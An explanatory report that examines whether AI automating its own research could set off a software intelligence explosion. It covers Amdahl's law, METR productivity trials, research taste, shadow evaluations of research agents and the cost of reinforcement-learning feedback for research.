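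The data rarely show which measure of research effort is right. Erdil and colleagues argue that the Jones equation should at least fit the record of progress better with a given measure of effort than without one, but they report that often no measure passes this test. This is a more basic problem than a wide margin of error, because in those cases the record doesn't even show that more effort brought faster progress.

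Experiments could avoid some of these difficulties because the experimenter sets the inputs instead of reconstructing them afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI agents as the labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also want estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes, which would show how far the findings of Gundlach and colleagues hold for newer methods.

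To separate the effects of data and algorithms, a team could train old and new designs on both old and new text collections. Results from small models would still leave doubt about whether a method works in the largest ones. Testing that requires training a model of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

### How far software could improve

Software can improve what a fixed stock of chips can do only up to a limit, so r, the return to software research, must eventually fall to zero. For example, no software could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI first automates all AI research, training efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits.

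One estimate of how much more efficient AI training could become starts with the human brain. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, a person has used about 10^24 by the age of 30. If training the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, matching the brain would make training 10,000 times as efficient, give or take a factor of 100.

The remaining 4 to 10 orders of magnitude would come from learning more efficiently than people do. An AI could study far more material than anyone sees in a lifetime, which they estimate would give a 10-fold to 100,000-fold gain, and the material could be more relevant and better presented. Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions, might give another 3-fold to 100-fold gain. Multiplying all the gains on their list gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower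 the top figure to 10 because some gains may overlap.

The comparison with the brain is the firmer part of this estimate because the brain is a working example, but it leaves out the work that evolution did before birth. Davidson and Houlden say the rest involves "a fair amount of guesswork", and they acknowledge that the total far exceeds any past gain in training efficiency. Even the disputed 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 is a little over four orders of magnitude.

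Even if the limit on software is far away, progress may accelerate only briefly. In the paper's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 and progress begins to slow after a sixth of the distance to the limit. With the limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the paper's range, that would happen after a little under two orders of magnitude. If r started at 2, progress would keep accelerating until halfway. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose scepticism the paper cites, doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

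Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit at least ten. These estimates also depend on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, which they assume is by a factor of 2 to 32. They think ten years of progress in one would probably require software to start more than ten orders of magnitude below its limit, and r to stay high until software was close to that limit.

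## From automated coding to faster research

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually start from the day AI does all the research. So far AI does only parts of it, and has got furthest with coding. Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of her time on coding and the rest on choosing ideas, waiting for experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, 100 hours of work shrink to 64, so research becomes 1.56 times as fast. If coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so research would be 1.67 times as fast.

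Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who reasoned the same way about spreading a program over many processors. If a share s of the work becomes g times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

1 / (1 − s + s/g)

If AI takes over a share s of research work, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent of the work, even if it did its part instantly.

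### When researchers change how they work

When coding gets faster, researchers can use extra code to replace some of their other work, so research doesn't have to combine the two in the fixed proportions that Amdahl's law assumes. A researcher who can get an experiment coded in minutes may test four versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best. She may also have AI build a tool that sorts results she used to read herself.

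The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily one input can replace another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic formula for the speed-up when researchers divide their time as well as possible:

[s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes g^s. The table applies it to the researcher who spends 40 per cent of her time coding.

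| σ | Coding ten times as fast | Coding free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.51 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.60 | no limit |

Reorganising helps in every row below the first, but it removes the ceiling only if σ is at least 1. A σ that high seems unlikely for research as a whole. Some experiments need a person to think about the result, and a researcher must still wait for a week-long training run to finish, however much code she writes in the meantime.

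Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa tried to use this figure to work out the gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and σ were 0, code output could at most double, because they would have no use for more. An eightfold rise means either that code has replaced other work or that much of the new code is worth little.

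Kwa favours the first explanation. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding 114 times as fast, with researchers spending only 3.5 per cent of their time on it. He finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. For values of σ from 0.5 to 2, the formula gives an uplift of 2.75 to 2.91. He settles on about 2.5 to account for AI helping less with the most important code.

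That figure depends heavily on the value of a line of code. Kwa reports that developers in an early METR trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. Correcting for this lowers his estimate to about 2, and accounting for code that people write only because it now takes almost no effort would lower it further. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

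### What trials and company records show

A randomised trial measures how long people take to finish a task, which avoids the problem of valuing lines of code. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

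METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

The follow-up probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. METR considers the results very weak evidence of how much the gain has grown and is changing the study's design.

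The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains among the tasks that developers did submit. The speed-up was 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which suggests that the tasks they didn't submit would have raised the average. The analysis can't show how much AI would have sped up those tasks.

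Company records cover more of what developers do, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

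The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 109 per cent, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so the study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Its preferred estimate is that AI increased output by 46 per cent. Output rose by about 12 per cent immediately on adoption, and the rest of the gain came as developers used the tools more. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, estimated average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

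The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in repositories (code collections) created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

The company's bottleneck was code review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded by reorganising, much as the reply to Amdahl's law predicts. AI reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 per cent, and the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to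 maintain.

AI developers' own public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI, but this gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor. For the most heavily automated contributors, which the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was below 30 per cent.

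### From code to finished software

A pull request is an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed AI's effects through to finished software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

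| What the developer produces | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues estimate from this pattern that σ between AI output and the human work at each later stage is 0.25. They also found that the number of new applications rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in the three months after release did not.

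Their estimate of σ, 0.25, is half of Kwa's minimum. If lines of code can rise 17-fold while commits rise less than threefold, an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code is weak evidence of a large gain in research. A laboratory can learn from an experiment without publishing a release or attracting users, so 0.25 may be too low for AI research. However, it comes from data on several stages of production, whereas Kwa inferred his estimate from a single number.

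Some people also gain far more from AI than the average. In the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI found a small but growing share of days on which a contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Technical workers seem to distinguish speed from value. In a survey by METR (2026), they reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

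### Cheaper AI labour and the tasks it cannot do

All these studies measured AI when it could do only some tasks. As models improve, AI becomes cheaper to use for tasks it can already do and also learns new ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls the first improvement efficiency and the second capability, and argues that a software intelligence explosion needs both.

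His starting point is an oddity in the Jones equation. Because it adds up all research labour in the same units, enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, enough copies of a weak AI would replace a strong one. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so σ is between 0 and 1, and the numbers of researchers and chips are fixed. Research effort, R, then takes the place of labour in the Jones equation. It has two upper limits:

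R ≤ human labour / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

R ≤ human labour + AI labour

The first limit is the ceiling in the "coding free" column above. If σ is 0.5 and only people can do 60 per cent of the tasks, research effort cannot exceed 2.8 times what the human researchers would supply alone, however cheap AI becomes. The ceiling rises to 11 times when the human-only share is 30 per cent, and to 100 times when it is 10 per cent. More efficient AI brings research effort closer to the ceiling, but the ceiling rises only when AI becomes capable of doing more of the human-only tasks.

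The second limit applies if AI learns new tasks without needing less compute to run. The same chips then provide the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. Research depends less on people, but the total supply of labour does not grow.

To find out whether progress accelerates, Tadepalli lets AI labour grow in proportion to A^η and the human-only share shrink in proportion to A^(−μ). The first limit then grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Over time, R grows as A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Putting this into the Jones equation and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λm−β), which rises only if λm is larger than β. That requires both of these:

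λη/β > 1 (efficiency)

λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1 (capability)

In the earlier example, AI did all the tasks, with η = 1, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The efficiency ratio was 1.2, so progress accelerated. If people still do some of the tasks and σ is 0.5, each doubling of A must also remove at least a quarter of the remaining human-only work to keep progress from slowing. If each doubling removes only a tenth, the capability ratio is about 0.36, and progress eventually slows however cheap AI labour becomes.

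In this model, AI never does all of the research, but an acceleration can still sustain itself if the share that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough. The rate of automation therefore matters more than when the last task is automated.

### Which condition is harder to meet

Tadepalli estimates both ratios from recent trends. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. These figures give a capability ratio of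 3.45.

He assumes σ is 0.61. If σ were instead 0.25, the value from Demirer and colleagues, the capability ratio would be about 1.8, and even at σ = 0 it would be about 1.35. So on these trends, poor substitution between tasks would not by itself prevent an explosion.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 random draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80 per cent of draws. Efficiency is also very uncertain, and the estimates he combines range from about 9 per cent a year to 3.2-fold a year.

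The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Models may remain unable to do some short tasks, such as deciding whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. If these tasks make up a fixed share of research, the share that only humans can do will stop falling at that level, and the acceleration will end.

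But it might end very late. If people kept a tenth of the work, the ceiling on research effort would be about 22 times the human level with σ at 0.25, or 100 times with σ at 0.5. If they kept 40 per cent, the ceilings would be 3.4 and 6.3 times, respectively. Tasks that AI can't do therefore set a low limit only if they are a large part of research. The model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of chips could keep research effort well below these ceilings.

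The cost of AI labour does not currently appear to be the main constraint. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon at roughly 3 per cent of the cost of human labour, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, which concerns how fast efficiency must keep growing once the number of chips is fixed.

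### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of these studies measure people working with AI. The NanoGPT experiment, in which the agents' gains soon ran out, instead compares agents working alone against people on the same AI research task. It uses a speedrun, a public contest to train the model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The speedrun has some relevance to larger models, since developers now widely use Muon, a training method that originated there.

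METR (2026) estimated how much human labour an improvement takes. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six changes that together made training 9.8 per cent faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind other changes, then raised those estimates because the model had undercounted the hours for the six. By these estimates, a 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The labour needed for each 1 per cent barely changed as training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5, so β was close to zero over that range. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

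METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The models started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have improved it by about 4 per cent.

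The agents did better with small budgets. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole speedrun. These figures depend strongly on the cost of human labour. If a 1 per cent speed-up costs people $1,000, both horizons fall below $200, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

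Wasteful experiments also made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs by METR's agents. METR thinks a better set-up would make the same gains cheaper but probably not much larger. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how most laboratories use AI. The study also left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results may already understate what agents can do (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*).

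The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's change to the way training data is loaded. But he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by varying the same few settings. The human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once they had a good idea, coding it was usually quick (ten minutes for one late record), so even instant coding would have saved them little time.

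## Research taste

Better judgement about what to try would have helped the speedrun's contributors more than faster coding. This judgement is part of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them.

Research taste matters more as coding gets faster. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, but its engineers can code only 60, and one experiment in twenty yields an improvement. The laboratory finds three improvements a month. Instant coding would raise this to five, at which point chips would be the limit. To find more with the same chips, the laboratory would have to learn more from each experiment. If it chose experiments well enough for one in ten to succeed, it would find ten improvements a month.

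### Taste in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first takes over all the coding and then catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, after which the company developing it no longer needs human researchers. The forecasters expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, because faster coding helps less and less once experiment compute runs short.

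The model uses the Jones equation, with research effort in place of labour:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

new ideas per year = research effort × A^(1−β)

Experiment throughput is the volume of experiments a company runs, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Doubling research taste has the same effect on progress as doubling throughput.

In the model, the median researcher's taste is 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7. This means the same experimental capacity would produce 3.7 times as much progress if the better researcher chose the experiments. Between these two levels, taste rises by a factor of about 1.5 for each standard deviation.

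The evidence for this spread is thin. A survey with twelve respondents supports the constant factor, at least within the human range. But Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* identifies no good way to quantify researcher quality. Pay is a poor guide because top researchers are also paid for bringing trade secrets and managing teams. Existing tests mostly contain small, isolated tasks.

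The model puts AI on the same scale and assumes that its taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. The forecasters estimated this rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. Taste is harder to score than the skills those measures cover, so it may well improve more slowly.

As an AI's research taste improves, it replaces every researcher whose taste is worse. The company gains little from this at first. In the model, an AI with median taste would raise the company's average taste by about 12 per cent, while one that matched the best researchers would raise it 3.4-fold.

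METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes its forecast without modelling research taste. In its model, research output depends on human labour, compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. The model does not include an AI that chooses experiments better than any person, though such an AI usually drives the AI Futures Project's fastest scenarios.

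### The taste-only condition

Suppose that AI does all the research while experiment throughput and training compute stay fixed. Effective compute can then grow only through algorithmic efficiency, A. Let m be the number of times AI taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, so that taste grows in proportion to A^m. Leaving out the constants, the equation becomes:

new ideas per year = A^m × A^(1−β)

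Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(m−β), which rises with A only if m is larger than β. The AI Futures Project calls the case where m > β a "taste-only singularity". The condition resembles the earlier one, λ > β, but there the acceleration came from having more AI researchers, whereas here it comes from choosing better experiments without running more of them.

With the forecasters' median values, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the condition fails. Each doubling of efficiency improves taste by 19 per cent, but keeping up the pace takes 24 per cent more research effort. The next doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 5 per cent longer. Taste doubles once for every four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of taste takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

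In the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which it built for *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. The group attributes most of the difference between that model and its new one to a lower estimate of how fast AI research taste improves. The new estimate is very uncertain. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17 per cent the times shrink at least as sharply as in the earlier model.

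The spread in research taste among human researchers affects the result because it determines how much each standard deviation is worth. The table varies the spread and keeps the other inputs at their median values.

| Taste of the best researchers (median = 1) | m | Time for each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.6 times as long |
| 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
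| 5.3 | 0.32 | the same |
| 10 | 0.44 | 18% shorter |

Progress slows down if the best researchers are four times as good as the median one and accelerates if they are six times as good. Nobody can measure taste precisely enough to tell these cases apart. A rate of improvement 27 per cent above the median estimate would also be enough to reach the threshold for acceleration.

The condition also extends the scale of human taste far beyond any human. At nine standard deviations above the median, an AI would choose experiments about 45 times as well as a typical researcher, and there may be no experiments that good to find. The full model includes a limit on taste, which this simplified condition omits. But returns might be higher above the human range, because an AI better than every previous researcher could find ideas that are easy for it but that nobody else could reach.

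Progress can still be fast if the condition fails, because the full model also includes growing compute and better coding. The forecasters warn that only some of their parameter values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the 38 per cent is best read as a summary of those guesses.

### Shadow evaluations

Few experiments have tested taste on real research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

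One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and full web access. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also abandoned marketable claims when the results contradicted them, and the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

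Even so, the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the tabular paper scored 1. The reviewers said the data and experiments were poorly justified, the conclusions did not follow, and the writing was very hard to understand.

The agents' failures of judgement are visible in their logs. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The tabular agent considered six approaches, tested them weakly, and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

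The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They could think of sensible experiments but not tell when an experiment was too weak to settle a question or when a direction was no longer worth pursuing.

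Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. This agent found a dataset with real changes, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent most of its budget testing hypotheses and had little left when it began to scale one up. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days and, like the first, made no new contribution.

Two questions and one repeat are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for the slow view, are on the core team, and the team acknowledges that its members' doubts about runaway AI could have influenced the design and interpretation. No human researchers tried the questions under the same six-day limit. More time probably would not have fixed the papers, because the agents committed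 themselves so early, but the comparison with months of human work is still uneven.

The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team also does not know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions like these. A company might advance mainly through many small improvements to things it can already measure.

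Agents have chosen experiments much more successfully when they had a clear score to improve. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic describes giving agents the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000.

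People had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment still shows that agents can manage without much taste if they can try many things and get a score showing which ones worked.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested smaller decisions. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

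Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64 per cent. Anthropic presents this as an early sign that models are getting better at such decisions. It does not claim the models are better than its researchers, since it picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

Another problem is that Claude, the judge, may favour suggestions that resemble its own. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The judge therefore does not always prefer a model's suggestion, though it could still have a milder bias.

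Together, the two results give a rough idea of how the models compare with researchers overall. If the 20 per cent figure also holds for Mythos Preview, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two-thirds of the researchers' moves were detours, which seems unlikely. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative because all the models faced the same moments, but with only 129 cases, chance could account for a good deal of it. The test also covers only the next step in a project that a person had already chosen.

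### Judging research in advance

Other tests ask models to judge research before seeing any results. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 model-written proposals. They used the scores to build a test of 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that choice 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and every other model was close to chance. Some models' answers changed considerably when the two proposals swapped places.

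The researchers often disagreed with one another too. Before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement reached 77 per cent only after they discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues removed the less certain judgements and the closer comparisons. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, and thought that both people and models needed more time to form a considered opinion.

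The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, which may differ from how useful the research would turn out to be, so a model could also disagree with the experts and be right. The LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* avoids this problem by using the rate at which papers later gather citations, and it reaches the conclusion in its title. Citации rates are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on how fashionable a topic is and how well known the authors are.

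Models can improve at this kind of judgement with the right data. Eleven leading models put management research pitches into the correct one of four quality tiers 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models with extra training on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts, so past decisions contain a pattern that a model can learn. But journal editors also judge how interesting a paper will be to readers, and an idea that interests readers may not improve an AI model.

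### A lasting human advantage?

Anthropic says that people have the advantage in research taste "for now". It suggests that taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned to do. It also accepts that a great researcher's judgement might not come from more compute and data, and might require a new type of model.

The LessWrong essay *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information. If that is right, AI can learn it too, and has some advantages over humans. A model could learn from all of a company's experiments, including unpublished failures, while a human researcher sees the results of only a small fraction.

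The same account suggests a limit on how fast taste can improve. Experience of past experiments becomes less useful as research moves on to new methods, so even an AI that had absorbed every old paper and log would need chips to run new experiments and keep its judgement up to date. The AI Futures Model leaves this out because it treats AI taste as depending on effective compute, not on how many experiments the AI has seen. If taste does depend on experiments, a fixed stock of chips would limit both the research and the improvement in taste, and m would be lower than the forecasters assume. Taste is also harder to train than coding because researchers get slow and unreliable feedback on their choices.

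The evidence that humans have better research taste than AI today is much stronger than the evidence that they always will. In November 2026, METR reported that models' capabilities for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, though its assessment still discussed limits in their judgement. Nobody has shown that taste is fundamentally different from the skills AI has already learned.

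Even a permanent human advantage in research taste might not slow progress much. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, and expects each person to direct far more research as Claude does the rest. If the share were 5 per cent, Amdahl's law would allow up to a 20-fold speed-up before people became the limit, given enough chips. But the agents in the shadow evaluations already had their research questions and still failed at decisions that came up throughout the project, such as which data to use, what a failed test meant and whether to start again. If people have to make those decisions too, their share of the work will be much larger than 5 per cent.

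## Slow feedback and weak verification in training research agents

Models became good at coding and mathematics partly because companies could train them on quick, reliable feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on the model's code. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

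A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts at a maths problem are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The algorithm makes every step of the correct attempts more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore takes very many attempts, which is practical when each check takes seconds.

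### Why research gives poor feedback

Machine learning research looks well suited to this method because it is done on computers and many experiments produce a numerical result. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI research lies between the two.

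An agent could write the code to test the earlier idea of training models on easy documents before hard ones in minutes, but the result might take hours for a small model and weeks for a large one. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* that experiments also use chips less efficiently than the agents do. One set of chips can generate text for many agents at once, whereas each experiment needs its own chips.

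The result is noisy too, because training the same model from different random starting points gives different scores. Suppose one idea is truly better than another by half a point, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With a single run of each, the worse idea scores higher about 36 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent requires averaging 22 runs of each idea.

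Results from small models are also imperfect predictors of results from large ones, but if every reward required a full-sized training run, each attempt would cost as much as training a new model.

Some good research has no obvious score, such as finding out why training runs keep crashing or showing that a popular method doesn't work. The essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives an extreme example of slow verification from astronomy. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but it took until 1838 for anyone to measure the shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth implies. In the meantime, astronomers made progress using judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a reward. Researchers can usually tell much sooner whether a new training method works, but the value of a new research direction can stay unclear for years.

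A research project may involve hundreds of decisions and yield only one score. Standard GRPO gives every decision in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces a poor choice of dataset if the project succeeds anyway. It separates good decisions from bad ones only by averaging over many projects.

### What research episodes cost

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, including its experiments. The table shows how much computation the experiments in 100,000 episodes would take. It excludes the agent's own computation and doesn't adjust for differences between types of GPU.

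| Experiments in one episode | GPU-hours per episode | GPU-hours for 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour on a seventh of a GPU | 0.14 | 14,000 |
| 25 minutes on 8 GPUs | 3.3 | 330,000 |
| 8 hours on 8 GPUs | 64 | 6.4 million |
| One week on 1,000 GPUs | 168,000 | 16.8 billion |

A company with 100,000 GPUs could supply 6.4 million GPU-hours in under three days. Supplying 16.8 billion would take it 19 years.

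More chips would not remove the wait for results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent for at least 460 steps of 80 episodes each, or about 37,000 episodes, each lasting up to an hour. If episodes took a week and each step had to wait for the one before, 460 steps would take almost nine years. A laboratory could start new episodes before the old ones finished, but the model would then learn from decisions made by an older version of itself.

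### Rewards from small experiments

The simplest remedy is to train on small tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters separately on each task, using the results of running its code as the reward. Training generally took one to three days on eight GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours per task. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) used similar feedback to train a model that drafts, debugs, improves and combines solutions.

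*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a way to generate tasks automatically from public datasets and train a smaller model to imitate GPT-5's work on them. Imitation needs no reward, but a model that only imitates is unlikely to surpass its teacher.

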